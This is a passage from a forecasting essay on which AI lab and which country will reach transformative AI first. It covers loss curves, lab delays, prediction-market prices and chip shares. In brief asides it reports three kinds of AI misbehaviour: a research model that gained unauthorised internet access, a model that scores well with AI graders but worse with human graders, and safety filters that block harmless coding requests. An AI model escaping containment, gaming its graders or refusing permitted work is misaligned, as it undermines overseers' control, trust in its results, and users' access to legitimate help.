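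A combined factor of 1 to 1.3 in favour of Anthropic over OpenAI seems about right for November. The work test and the standard ARC-AGI-3 score favour Anthropic, while the proofs, the lower cost and GDPx favour OpenAI. November's results are probably stronger evidence about when transformative AI will arrive than about which of the two companies will build it first, because the record on Epoch AI's index jumped. An earlier date mainly raises both companies' chances relative to everyone further behind.

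### Models that labs keep to themselves

Labs have withheld strong models for years. In 2024 Anthropic promised a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and then stopped mentioning it. Bloomberg reported that its timetable had slipped, and some readers concluded that the training run had failed. According to SemiAnalysis, quoted in Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, the run had gone well, and Anthropic was using the model to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge its answers. A Sonnet with most of the larger model's ability was much easier to sell, since Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for Sonnet and $75 for its previous Opus model.

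A lab may skip a launch because the model is bad or because it is more useful inside the company, so a missing release has a likelihood ratio closer to 1 than it seems.

Safety concerns can also keep a model private. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. That lead is in released models. If we date a model from the day it works inside the lab, Anthropic lost much less, because its researchers could keep using Mythos. Outsiders who followed public rankings that spring were underestimating Anthropic by some months.

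The same problem affects estimates of speed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could still explain Anthropic's results as a single jump with Mythos and no change of pace. When METR included internal models, it fitted a trend of 29 points a year. At that rate, the three-point margins at the top of such an index equal about five weeks of progress, compared with eleven weeks at 14 points a year.

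### What OpenAI's loss figures add

On 22 November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its base models, a measure that doesn't depend on benchmarks. It is the logarithmic loss used to grade forecasts, averaged over a model's predictions of each next token (a word or part of one). OpenAI calls it log-perplexity and measures it on part of its own code kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began solving open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% for the first of these models to 47% for the last.

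*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, excluding the newest internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

How much this acceleration should raise OpenAI's chances depends on its cause. If AI is now designing better training methods at OpenAI, the pace may continue or increase. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that the default explanation should be more mundane: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and a stock of unused compute in quick succession. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only a smaller part to automation,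 although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

The difference also affects the date. OpenAI expects new transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take under five months at the recent rate and nearly three years at the old one. On gw's account, the true rate should lie between these two rates once OpenAI has used up its backlog.

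Loss is a poor way to compare labs. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. But each lab measures loss on different text in different units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. The figures below come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

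| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A forecaster who ranked the four models by loss alone would have put GPT-4.5 first because it has the lowest loss, but it scores 12 points less than o3.

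The only direct comparison between companies comes from Microsoft, which tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's text, split into tokens the same way, and got 0.819. thezvi quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, placing MAI-2 near the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. At the recent rate of improvement, going from 0.819 to 0.76 would take about four and a half months. Forecasters who count Microsoft under "Other" have some reason to raise the probability of "Other" slightly, though a good base model is only half of what Microsoft would need.

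The measurements also have problems. The test set is small, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, which can shift the loss without any change in ability. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact, which thezvi doubts but can't rule out.

### Scores tuned to a ranking

A public score can also be too high. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation in Arena's ranking, where it came second. The version Meta released to the public came 32nd.

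Testing many versions and publishing the best score has a similar effect, even without tuning. Suppose a lab has ten equally good versions of a model and the test has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 7.7 points above the model's true level.

Suppose B had a 40% chance of turning a weak result into a strong one by tuning, and that this chance is the same whether or not B will be first. The chance of a strong score becomes 70% if B will be first and 61% otherwise. The ratio of these chances falls from 1.43 to 1.15, so B's probability of being first rises only to 29.2% instead of 33.9%.

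Some of Astra's scores may have this problem in a milder form. thezvi finds that Astra is very good at producing work that AI graders mark highly. If so, it should do worse when people grade its work by hand, as it did on Epoch AI's tasks. That single result could have other causes, but it is a reason to give less weight to scores that depend on automatic grading.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted better protection for its weights and better alignment first, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American labs are often only a few months apart.

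*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the delay will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks his model understates the effect a little. Under the lead formula, a leader with a three-month lead has a 77% chance at a one-year horizon. Losing three days of that lead would lower the chance by less than one percentage point, while losing six weeks would lower it to 66%.

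The reason is that research continues while pretraining waits. Anthropic's staff can still look for better training methods, and the chips reserved for the run can do experiments or reinforcement learning on existing models. A run that starts in January will use whatever they have found by then, so the finished model should be nearly as good as a model finished on that later date would have been anyway. The main loss is the help that the new model would have given Anthropic's researchers in the meantime. If it would have made them 5% faster than they are with today's models, going without it for 42 days costs about 42 × 0.05 / 1.05 = 2 days. (The 5% is an invented figure, and Lifland's model is more detailed.)

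Anthropic announced a second change the same day, which sounds smaller but may slow the company down more. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make future models more capable. Amodei also wants a law that makes every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days. The table gives Lifland's median estimates, except in the last column, which gives those from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). That paper used the same underlying model.

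| Wait before using each new model for AI research | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The waits slow progress more than the training delay does because they recur with every model, including later ones that would greatly speed up research. The total time lost is still far less than the sum of the waits, since researchers keep using the previous model during each wait, and it is only slightly worse.

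A pause hurts a lab's chances of being first more if its rivals don't pause too. A law that bound all American labs equally would leave their order much as it is. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to Anthropic, and two weeks is a sizeable part of a typical lead, since the median gap between record-setting models has recently been about seven weeks. If Anthropic kept to the rule until AI research was fully automated and no other lab followed, a three-month lead would shrink to about two and a half months. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff, including senior team leaders, to safety and security work, which Lifland's estimate of two to three days doesn't take into account.

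A pause may also hurt rivals, because a leader that holds back its models gives them less to learn from. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares followers to cyclists riding in a leader's slipstream. The effect is smaller if Anthropic only postpones a training run, since its current models stay on sale.

A delay might also mean that a lab is far enough ahead to wait without losing its lead, that it has seen something alarming in a new model, or that it has a technical problem and would rather cite safety. These explanations have different implications for the lab's chances of being first, so unless a forecaster can tell them apart, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic's strategy of setting an example for other labs works better if Anthropic is in the lead, which gives him a reason to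 choose delays that set Anthropic back only a little.

Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month". Anyone who had read it should have updated their forecast then, and not again when the delay was announced on 30 November. Outsiders can't check the original start date and won't see the new one, but a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risks, so some delay is probably real.

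### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI's pause was shorter and stricter than Anthropic's delay. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. If all progress had stopped, OpenAI's lead would have shortened by 11 days. Other research continued, so the pause probably shortened its lead by less than that. OpenAI still probably lost more per day than Anthropic did, because its pause also stopped work on existing models.

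The incident that caused the pause also suggests that OpenAI had a capable model and weak containment. A forecaster might slightly raise her estimate of how capable OpenAI's private models are, and also raise the probability that another incident, or a government, will stop the company for longer. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than seven weeks after the pause ended and drew level with Anthropic on Epoch AI's index, so any setback from the pause was too small for outsiders to see.

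## What crowds and betting markets have said, and how they changed their minds

Several public sites collect forecasts about the AI race. On some, people estimate who will build AGI first, a question that may take decades to settle. On others, they bet on which company will top a ranking a few weeks or months later.

### The long-range forecasts

On 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5, Metaculus opened its question about who will develop the first AGI. Manifold's question about who will first reveal human-level AGI is older.

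| Site and date | Forecasters | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | Everybody else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, April 2025 | 51 | 20% | 31% | 16% | 33% |
| Manifold, November 2025 | 60 | 24% | 29% | 12% | 36% |
| Metaculus, late November 2025 | 61 | 35.2% | 21.5% | 17.7% | 25.6% |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | 78 | 33.1% | 21.6% | 26.4% | 18.9% |

(Manifold's November figures add up to slightly more than 100%.) By about July 2026, 98 people had answered the Metaculus question.

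The biggest change is Anthropic's rise of 8.7 percentage points on Metaculus in about half a year. Of those points, 2.1 came from Alphabet, none from OpenAI, and the rest from contenders outside the top three. Anthropic's odds of being first rose from 0.215 to 0.359, the same change that would follow from evidence 1.7 times as likely to appear if Anthropic will be first than if it won't. That seems reasonable, since Anthropic took the top of Arena's ranking and trained Mythos during this period.

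New forecasters may explain part of the rise. If the Metaculus figure were a plain average and the original 61 forecasters had kept their forecasts, the 17 newcomers would have needed to give Anthropic 58% on average. But Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so a lower average from the newcomers could have produced the same rise.

In November 2025, the favourite was OpenAI on Manifold and Alphabet on Metaculus. The sites' different resolution rules may explain part of this difference. Wording matters even on a single site. Around the same time, The Information reported that two Manifold markets had Google DeepMind as the favourite to develop AGI first.

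Surveys of AI researchers cover when transformative AI will arrive, but none seems to cover which company will build it first. The closest forecast, reported in 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), is much narrower. In August, what the Taiwanese outlet calls a panel of eight experts estimated companies' chances of leading the coding section of LiveBench, a set of automatically graded tests, on 31 December. Their median estimates were 36.7% for OpenAI and 35.0% for Anthropic. On Kalshi, traders were offering almost 60 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if Anthropic wins.

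Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led that ranking by two points, and the traders seem to have given this lead more weight than the panel did. Seven of the eight panellists thought a new coding model from OpenAI was the most likely cause of a change in the order. The panel's caution looks sensible, because four months remained and the median gap between record-setting models on Epoch AI's index is about seven weeks.

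### Betting on who tops a ranking

Bettors put far more money into contracts on Arena's ranking, which is based on users' votes. The table shows some of these prices, from Kalshi and Polymarket (an exchange where people bet in cryptocurrency), alongside Metaculus's long-range forecast.

| Question | Date of the price | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AGI (Metaculus) | June 2026 | 33% | 26% | 22% |
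| Top of Arena, end of 2026 (Polymarket) | mid-June 2026 | 15% | 67% | 11% |
| Top of Arena, end of 2026 (Kalshi) | 14 August 2026 | – | 66.2% | 14.5% |
| Top of Arena, end of October (Polymarket) | 13 October 2026 | 70% | 23% | under 1% |
| Top of Arena, end of November (Polymarket) | 24 November 2026 | 97.25% | 1.45% | – |

The June price comes from Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, the August price from Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão já negocia US$8,7 milhões* (2026), the October price from 商傳媒, and the November price from DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026).

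In June, Anthropic was the clear favourite to top Arena at the end of the year, while Metaculus forecasters thought Alphabet was more likely to build AGI first. Both forecasts can be right, because someone who expects a long race may think that Google's chips will eventually matter more than which chatbot people prefer this winter.

The amount of money behind these prices varies widely. Polymarket's monthly contracts each drew between $2.9 million and $36.3 million from August 2025 to October 2026. Its year-end contract had drawn only $11,618 by mid-June, so a few hundred dollars might have moved the price. Kalshi's equivalent contract had drawn $8.7 million by mid-August.

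Google won the monthly Polymarket contract from August 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic from February to September, and Google again in October. Anybody who always named the previous month's winner would have been right in 12 of the 14 months after the first, or 86% of the time, so a high price for the current leader takes little foresight. The October price is more impressive, because traders put Google at 70% after Anthropic had won eight months in a row. By then, though, they could see how the votes were going.

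The August favourite to lead at the end of the year will probably lose. On 24 November Google's models held the top three places on Arena, and one of them led Kalshi's market for December. But a contender with a 66% chance should lose about one time in three, so one loss wouldn't show that the August price was wrong.

Kalshi's monthly contracts are for particular models, while Polymarket's are for companies. DeFi Rate warns that adding up the prices of the listed Claude models doesn't give Anthropic's chance of winning, because Kalshi may not have listed the model that wins. Every listed Kalshi contract lost in three of fifteen months (July, September and October 2026). Google and Anthropic won those months on Polymarket, so the winning companies were familiar and only their models were missing from Kalshi's list. Companies can be missing too. In August, the start-up Abacus.AI had the fifth-best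 model on LiveBench's coding ranking but no Kalshi contract, and all nine listed contracts pay nothing if an unlisted company tops that ranking.

### How votes become scores

Arena turns its users' votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every AI model a strength, s. The chance that voters prefer model i to model j is

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j).

This is the contest formula with two contestants and r = 1. Arena publishes the strengths on a logarithmic scale, as scores R. In terms of scores, the formula becomes

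P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400)).

A computer finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable. Suppose model X wins 60 of its 100 votes against Y. X is 1.5 times as strong as Y, which is a gap of 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points. If Y also wins 60 of 100 against Z, X should be 2.25 times as strong as Z and win 69% of their votes, even if nobody has compared them. Beating a strong opponent therefore raises a score more than beating a weak one.

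On 24 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,539 points, Argon 1,528 and Neon 1,523. By the formula, Carbon's 16-point lead over Neon means voters would choose it only 52% of the time. Arena would need about 3,800 direct votes between Carbon and Argon to tell their 11-point gap from a tie with 95% confidence, if it relied on those votes alone. A contract pays a dollar for first place and nothing for second, regardless of the size of the gap.

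Details of the rules can decide a close contest. Both exchanges use the ranking without "style control", a statistical correction for the length and formatting of answers, which can win votes even when the content is no better. On 31 December, Kalshi will check the ranking at 10 a.m. New York time and Polymarket at noon, so they could have different winners if the ranking changes between those times. If companies tie on both rank and unrounded score, Polymarket gives the win to the one whose name comes first in the alphabet.

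### Why the top of a ranking is a poor guide to the race

The Arena contracts made OpenAI's research look much weaker than Epoch AI's index did. OpenAI won none of the fifteen monthly contracts, but it led the index on about four fifths of the days between March 2023 and early June 2026. In October 2026, traders gave it less than a 1% chance of topping Arena, weeks after GPT-6 Astra had taken first place on the index.

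Kalshi's contract for June 2026 went to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, even though Anthropic had since released Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, both of which scored higher on tests of difficult work. Most people who vote on Arena ask everyday questions, and they may not notice, or may not like, what a more capable model adds to the answers.

A forecaster can still use a ranking contract, as long as she estimates how much the result would tell her. In the toy race, suppose lab A has a 65% chance of topping a ranking at the end of the year. She thinks A would have a 38% chance of being first to transformative AI if it tops the ranking and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Her overall figure is

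0.65 × 38% + 0.35 × 30% = 35.2%.

If the price of A's contract falls to 15%, and nothing else about A has changed, her figure becomes 0.15 × 38% + 0.85 × 30% = 31.2%. A drop of 50 percentage points in the market lowers her forecast by four. (All these figures are invented.)

Other rankings may deserve a larger gap between the two conditional probabilities. The reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, for example, requires learning to solve unfamiliar puzzles, which is closer to what transformative AI would need than winning votes for chat answers. Around May 2026, Manifold traders gave OpenAI a 32% chance of being the first lab to score 50% on the test, Anthropic 26% and Google 23%. But only 22 people had traded, and the question's creator hadn't finally decided which kinds of system would count.

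### Prices around two releases

In the days before GPT-5 came out, Manifold's *What organization will top the LLM leaderboards on LMArena* (2025) had Google at 44% and OpenAI at 26% to lead at the end of that year. On Polymarket, OpenAI's price to lead at the end of August reached 75%. These figures suggest that traders expected GPT-5 to take the lead and soon lose it. On release day, Goldman (2025) also wrote in *Will GPT-5 let OpenAI break away from the pack?* that leads in generative AI don't last long.

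Marcus recounts in *GPT-5* that OpenAI's price then fell from 75% to 14% within an hour. He presents the drop as a sign of how much credibility OpenAI had lost that night.

Traders were probably reacting to the contract's scoring rules more than to anything about OpenAI's research. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* gives the full rules, which used Arena scores with style control off. GPT-5 came first in Arena's default ranking, which applies style control, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead without it. Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* records that Google won the contract, while OpenAI kept first place on Epoch AI's index until November.

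The long-range forecasts barely moved. On Manifold, OpenAI's chance of being first to reveal AGI fell from 31% in April 2025 to 29% in November.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 (Miller 2026, *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5*). Two days later, Polymarket traders gave Anthropic a 49% chance of topping Arena at the end of June, down about seven points from a week earlier (Orrery, *Will Anthropic have the best AI model at the end of June*). The price recovered to 72% by mid-May (Orrery, *The market moved*) and reached 80% by early June (Accrue, *Will Anthropic have the best AI model at the end of June*), and Anthropic did top Arena at the end of the month.

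The seven-point fall may have been reasonable, because a new model from a strong rival might well have overtaken Anthropic, and it took some weeks of voting to find out that it hadn't.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government, citing national security, ordered it to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 altogether. In mid-June, Kalshi traders put the chance that access would return before 1 July at 57%, before 10 July at 67% and before 17 July at 75%. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, missing the first of those deadlines by a day. The traders' prices had implied a 10% chance that it would return between 1 and 9 July.

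The suspension changed who could use the model but not what Anthropic knew how to build, so forecasts of who will be first should have changed very little. Anthropic lost some revenue and customer feedback. The order was also evidence that the government is willing to intervene, but that matters more for the chance of state control and for all American labs than for Anthropic's position among its rivals.

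The same news could have decided a bet on Arena, because people can't vote for a model they can't use. Anthropic still won the June contract, thanks to Opus 4.6.

Fable 5's public scores from after the suspension may also understate what Anthropic's own researchers can get out of the model. 商傳媒 reports that Anthropic brought it back with new safety filters, which interfere with some harmless coding and debugging requests.

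### What is wrong with the long-range questions

If ranking contracts measure the wrong thing, forecasts of who will develop AGI first are an alternative, but they have other problems. One is that few people make them. By June 2026, 78 people on Metaculus had forecast who would develop the first AGI, while about 1,900 had forecast when it would arrive. Good Judgment Open's question about the ARC Prize, whose winner was not among the listed options, attracted 23 forecasters, while a typical question on the site had 136 in its first six months. In April 2025, a trader wrote under Manifold's question, "This deserves more liquidity", meaning that too little money was at stake.

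The wait for an answer also weakens the incentive to be right. The Metaculus question stays open until the end of 2075. Suppose a betting contract on a similar question cost 22 cents and paid a dollar if a certain lab won. A trader who thinks the lab's chance is 33% expects to get back 1.5 times what she pays. That is a return of about 8% a year if the contract settles in five years, but less than 1% a year if it settles in fifty. In the second case she would do better with a savings account, so the wrong price could last for decades.

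Metaculus rewards forecasters with points and reputation instead of money, but with the same delay. One of its scores, the spot score, depends only on the forecast a person held at a single moment, which for this question was 11 August 2025, four days after it opened. Revising the forecast after that doesn't improve the spot score.

Market prices may also differ from traders' probabilities because a bet on who builds transformative AI pays out only in a world that has it. If that world is very rich, an extra dollar will matter less than it does now. If things have gone badly wrong, the exchange may not exist, and traders may not be alive to collect. A trader who thinks one lab's victory would be much more dangerous than another's therefore has a reason to pay less for that lab's contract, even if she thinks both are equally likely to win. A lab might also keep its AGI secret, and the judges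 could then credit the wrong lab.

A trader who can sell early doesn't have to care about the outcome. Lance! describes people who buy a contract on Grok at 9 cents, hoping xAI will announce something, then sell at 30 cents when it does. They make money by predicting what other traders will soon believe. This can make prices respond to news faster, but prices may then reflect expected headlines more than expected results.

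Copying is harder to see. Metaculus usually shows people the crowd's forecast, and a betting site has to show its price. The author of Manifold's question about Arena quoted Polymarket's prices in the description, so traders on one site started from the opinion of another. When n forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ (rho), their average is only as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

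independent forecasters. With 78 people and an invented correlation of 0.3, that comes to about three. Agreement between Metaculus and Manifold is weaker support than it looks for the same reason, since many people read both.

Short-term contracts have better-informed traders, because someone inside a lab may know next month's release date, while hardly anyone there knows who will build AGI first. This advantage is sometimes improper. The Information reported that companies were trying to stop employees from betting on confidential information, at a time when bets on the release of one OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million.

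### A test for over-reaction

A crowd can revise its forecasts too much or too little, and people usually notice only the dramatic cases. In 2021 the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published a test for this that compares how much a forecast moves with how much its uncertainty falls.

They measure the uncertainty in a probability p as p(1 − p). It is 0 when p is 0% or 100%, and highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%. They measure movement as the square of each change in p, added up over time. If a forecaster uses Bayes' rule with correct likelihoods, then on average

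expected total squared movement = expected reduction in p(1 − p).

The expected squared change in a probability equals the expected fall in uncertainty because today's probability must equal the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities. If today's probability is p and tomorrow's is q, then E[q] = p. The expected squared change is E[q²] − 2pE[q] + p², which simplifies to E[q²] − p². With uncertainty measured as p(1 − p), the expected fall is p − p² − E[q] + E[q²], which also simplifies to E[q²] − p².

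In the toy race, for example, Lab B's release has a 39% chance of being strong, which raises B's probability from 26.4% to 33.9%, and a 61% chance of being weak, which lowers it to 21.6%. The expected squared movement is 0.39 × 0.075² + 0.61 × 0.048², or about 0.0036. Uncertainty falls by the same amount on average, from 0.1943 to 0.1907. The equality holds only on average over both outcomes, because a strong release alone would raise uncertainty by moving B's probability closer to 50%.

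When a question is settled, p becomes 0 or 1 and no uncertainty remains, so the expected total movement over the question's life equals the initial value of p(1 − p). Too much movement is a sign that people over-reacted, and too little is a sign that they responded too slowly or had stopped paying attention.

OpenAI's contract for August 2025 gives three prices to work with: 75% before the drop, 14% an hour later and 0% when Google won. The movement is

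(0.75 − 0.14)² + (0.14 − 0)² = 0.372 + 0.020 = 0.392.

Initial uncertainty was 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.188, so the price moved about 2.1 times the average amount expected under the test.

The movement in a single contract mostly reflects whether the favourite won, so this result is weak evidence of over-reaction. Any 75% favourite that loses will tend to produce a similar one. If the price had stayed at 75% and then gone straight to 0% at the end, the movement would have been 0.75² = 0.563, or three times the starting uncertainty. If it had instead gone straight to 100% because OpenAI won, the movement would have been 0.25² = 0.063, or a third of the starting uncertainty. With a true chance of 75%, the average movement is 0.75 × 0.063 + 0.25 × 0.563 = 0.188, which equals the starting uncertainty, as the test requires.

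Two other contracts about the same companies give very different ratios: Anthropic's June 2026 contract on Polymarket, and a Kalshi contract on whether OpenAI would list its shares before Anthropic. Lance! reports that OpenAI's price on Kalshi fell from 84% in May 2026 to 13% in August, after Anthropic filed its papers. Anthropic listed in November.

| Contract | Prices | Squared movement | Uncertainty at the start | Ratio |
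|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tops Arena, August 2025 | 75%, 14%, 0% | 0.392 | 0.188 | 2.1 |
| Anthropic tops Arena, June 2026 | 56%, 49%, 72%, 80%, 100% | 0.104 | 0.246 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI lists before Anthropic | 84%, 13%, 0% | 0.521 | 0.134 | 3.9 |

The share listing has the highest ratio, although the traders had an excellent reason to change their minds. The three contracts combined have a ratio of 1.8. This isn't evidence about prediction markets in general, since journalists wrote about two of the contracts because their prices had swung so far. The prices here are also days or months apart. Leaving out the prices in between doesn't bias the test against a good forecaster, but it hides swings that reversed, which are the usual sign of over-reaction.

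A fair test of whether traders over-react needs many contracts, chosen before anyone looks at their prices. Suppose each contract starts at 75% and jumps straight to its result, and that traders over-react enough to raise average movement by 20%. Distinguishing this from chance would take roughly 130 independent contracts. Collecting that many monthly contracts on Arena would take about eleven years, and consecutive months aren't independent. Using every daily price would considerably reduce the number of contracts needed.

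### Small and frequent updates

In *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues studied more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions from a four-year forecasting tournament. The most accurate forecasters changed their probabilities often and by small amounts, while the least accurate tended to either repeat their original forecast or make rare, large revisions.

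This doesn't prove that making smaller updates would turn a bad forecaster into a good one. Forecasters who updated often also looked up more information, and those who made small updates tended to start from better forecasts, which needed less correction. But training in how to estimate probabilities did improve accuracy, partly by making people's updates smaller, so small updates are probably more than a by-product of talent.

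Most questions in that tournament settled within months, and the forecasters learned how they had done. Nobody gets that kind of feedback on who will build transformative AI. There may be even more reason to make small updates on that question, because a single release or ranking is such weak evidence about an event that could be years away. But there is less reason to update often, since a forecaster who checks the news every day will mostly see noise and the release cycle.

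A monthly review is a reasonable compromise. Suppose the forecaster in the toy race starts with B at 26.4% and reviews that estimate twelve times in a year. Each month's news has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, in B's favour in eight months and against B in four. The four extra good months multiply B's odds by 1.1⁴, or about 1.46, so B ends the year at 34.4%. No single month moves her estimate by more than about two percentage points, but together they raise B's chance slightly more than the one strong release did.

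Some news does justify a large, immediate change in a forecast. Traders who adjusted their estimates slowly after Anthropic filed to list its shares would have been wrong for longer. The equivalent in the AI race would be credible evidence that one lab had automated nearly all of its research while its rivals had not.

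## From labs to countries: the United States, China and the rest

Governments usually care more about which country is first than about which lab. A forecaster who already has a probability for each lab can get close to a forecast for each country by adding up the probabilities of its labs. After B's strong release, the toy race has A at 31.6%, B at 33.9% and C at 15.8%, which gives the American labs a combined 81.3%. D, the only Chinese lab on the list, has 7.9%.

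The remaining 10.8% belongs to Other, which she also has to divide among countries. Suppose she gives 60% of it to the United States, 30% to China and 10% to everywhere else (these shares are invented).

| Country | Named labs | From Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 81.3% | 6.5% | 87.8% |
| China | 7.9% | 3.2% | 11.1% |
| Rest of the world | 0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

China's total depends much more on this split than America's does. If China got 60% of Other and the United States got 30%, China's total would rise by almost a third, from 11.1% to 14.4%, while the US total would fall only to 84.5%.

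Dividing Other in the same proportions as the named labs would give China about 9% of it, which is probably too little. A list with three American labs and one Chinese lab leaves most of the Chinese contenders in Other. If the Chinese lab were DeepSeek, for example, Other would include Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and any Chinese state project.

The Metaculus forecasts from June 2026 allow a rough estimate of China's chances. Forecasters gave Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI a combined 81%. The other 19% had to cover xAI, Meta and new American labs as well as China, so they must have put China well below 19%.

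### Why labs in one country rise and fall together

Adding the labs' probabilities is correct even if their fortunes are linked, because only one of them can be first. The links matter when revising the forecast after news. News about a single lab mostly moves probability between that lab and other labs in the same country. B's release raised B's probability by 7.5 percentage points, but most of that gain came from A and C, so the American total rose by only 1.4 points with the same split of Other.

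News about chips, electricity or the law affects all of a country's labs at once. Suppose China's 11% were split evenly among ten labs, and a new chip factory doubled each one's odds against every American lab. Each Chinese lab would rise from 1.1% to 2%, which is easy to miss, but China's total would rise to 20%.

A war over Taiwan would be the largest shock of this kind. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, could stop supplying every American lab on the same day, although the chips already in data centres would keep running. Suppose the forecaster sees a 10% chance of such a war before transformative AI arrives, and gives China a 25% chance of being first if it happens and 9.5% if it doesn't. These average to 11%. If the chance of war rose to 30%, China would go up to 14%, while B would fall only from 33.9% to 32.7%. (The figures are guesses, and a war might hurt China's labs just as badly.)

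An American law that slowed every American lab would also be a shared shock, but perhaps a smaller one than it seems. ChinaTalk considers two versions. Limits on compute, or on using AI for AI research, would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If the law instead let labs keep building but delayed the release of each new model by six months, the lead might not shrink at all, because Chinese labs would have less to copy.

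### The case for the United States

The best-known argument, *Why America Wins*, is almost entirely about chips. It comes from AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. TSMC depends on equipment from America and its allies, and since 2022 the United States has barred the company from selling advanced chips to China. The group estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and expected these shares to hold through 2027. Chinese companies paid about 60% more for computing power than they would have without the controls, and spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies did.

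Each country divides its chips among many companies, so America's fivefold lead in chips doesn't give any one American lab a fivefold advantage. By the same estimates, Google had about 15% of the world's compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. AI Futures Project therefore assumes that from 2026 China concentrates its compute in a single national project, which gets 10 percentage points of the country's 15% share of the world total, while the leading American company grows to 15–20%. Under these assumptions, China stays three to six months behind through 2028.

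That assumption is generous to China, as AI Futures Project acknowledges, and makes the race closer than the title suggests. If the national project and the leading American company were the only contenders, the contest formula with r = 1 would give China a 33–40% chance of winning. Adding two more American labs, each with 10% of the world's compute, would lower that chance to 20–22%.

China doesn't seem to have centralised its AI development so far. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) described a brutal price war in October, in a domestic market with more than 1,100 large language models.

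The AI Futures Project also considers whether Chinese talent could make up for the missing chips, and doubts it for three reasons. Research secrets leak in every direction, so neither country stays far ahead on methods. The United States recruits from the whole world, and extra researchers need chips to test their ideas. In the group's model of automated research, having a thousand times as many top-class researchers makes progress only 25 times faster, so it thinks a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent would make very little difference.

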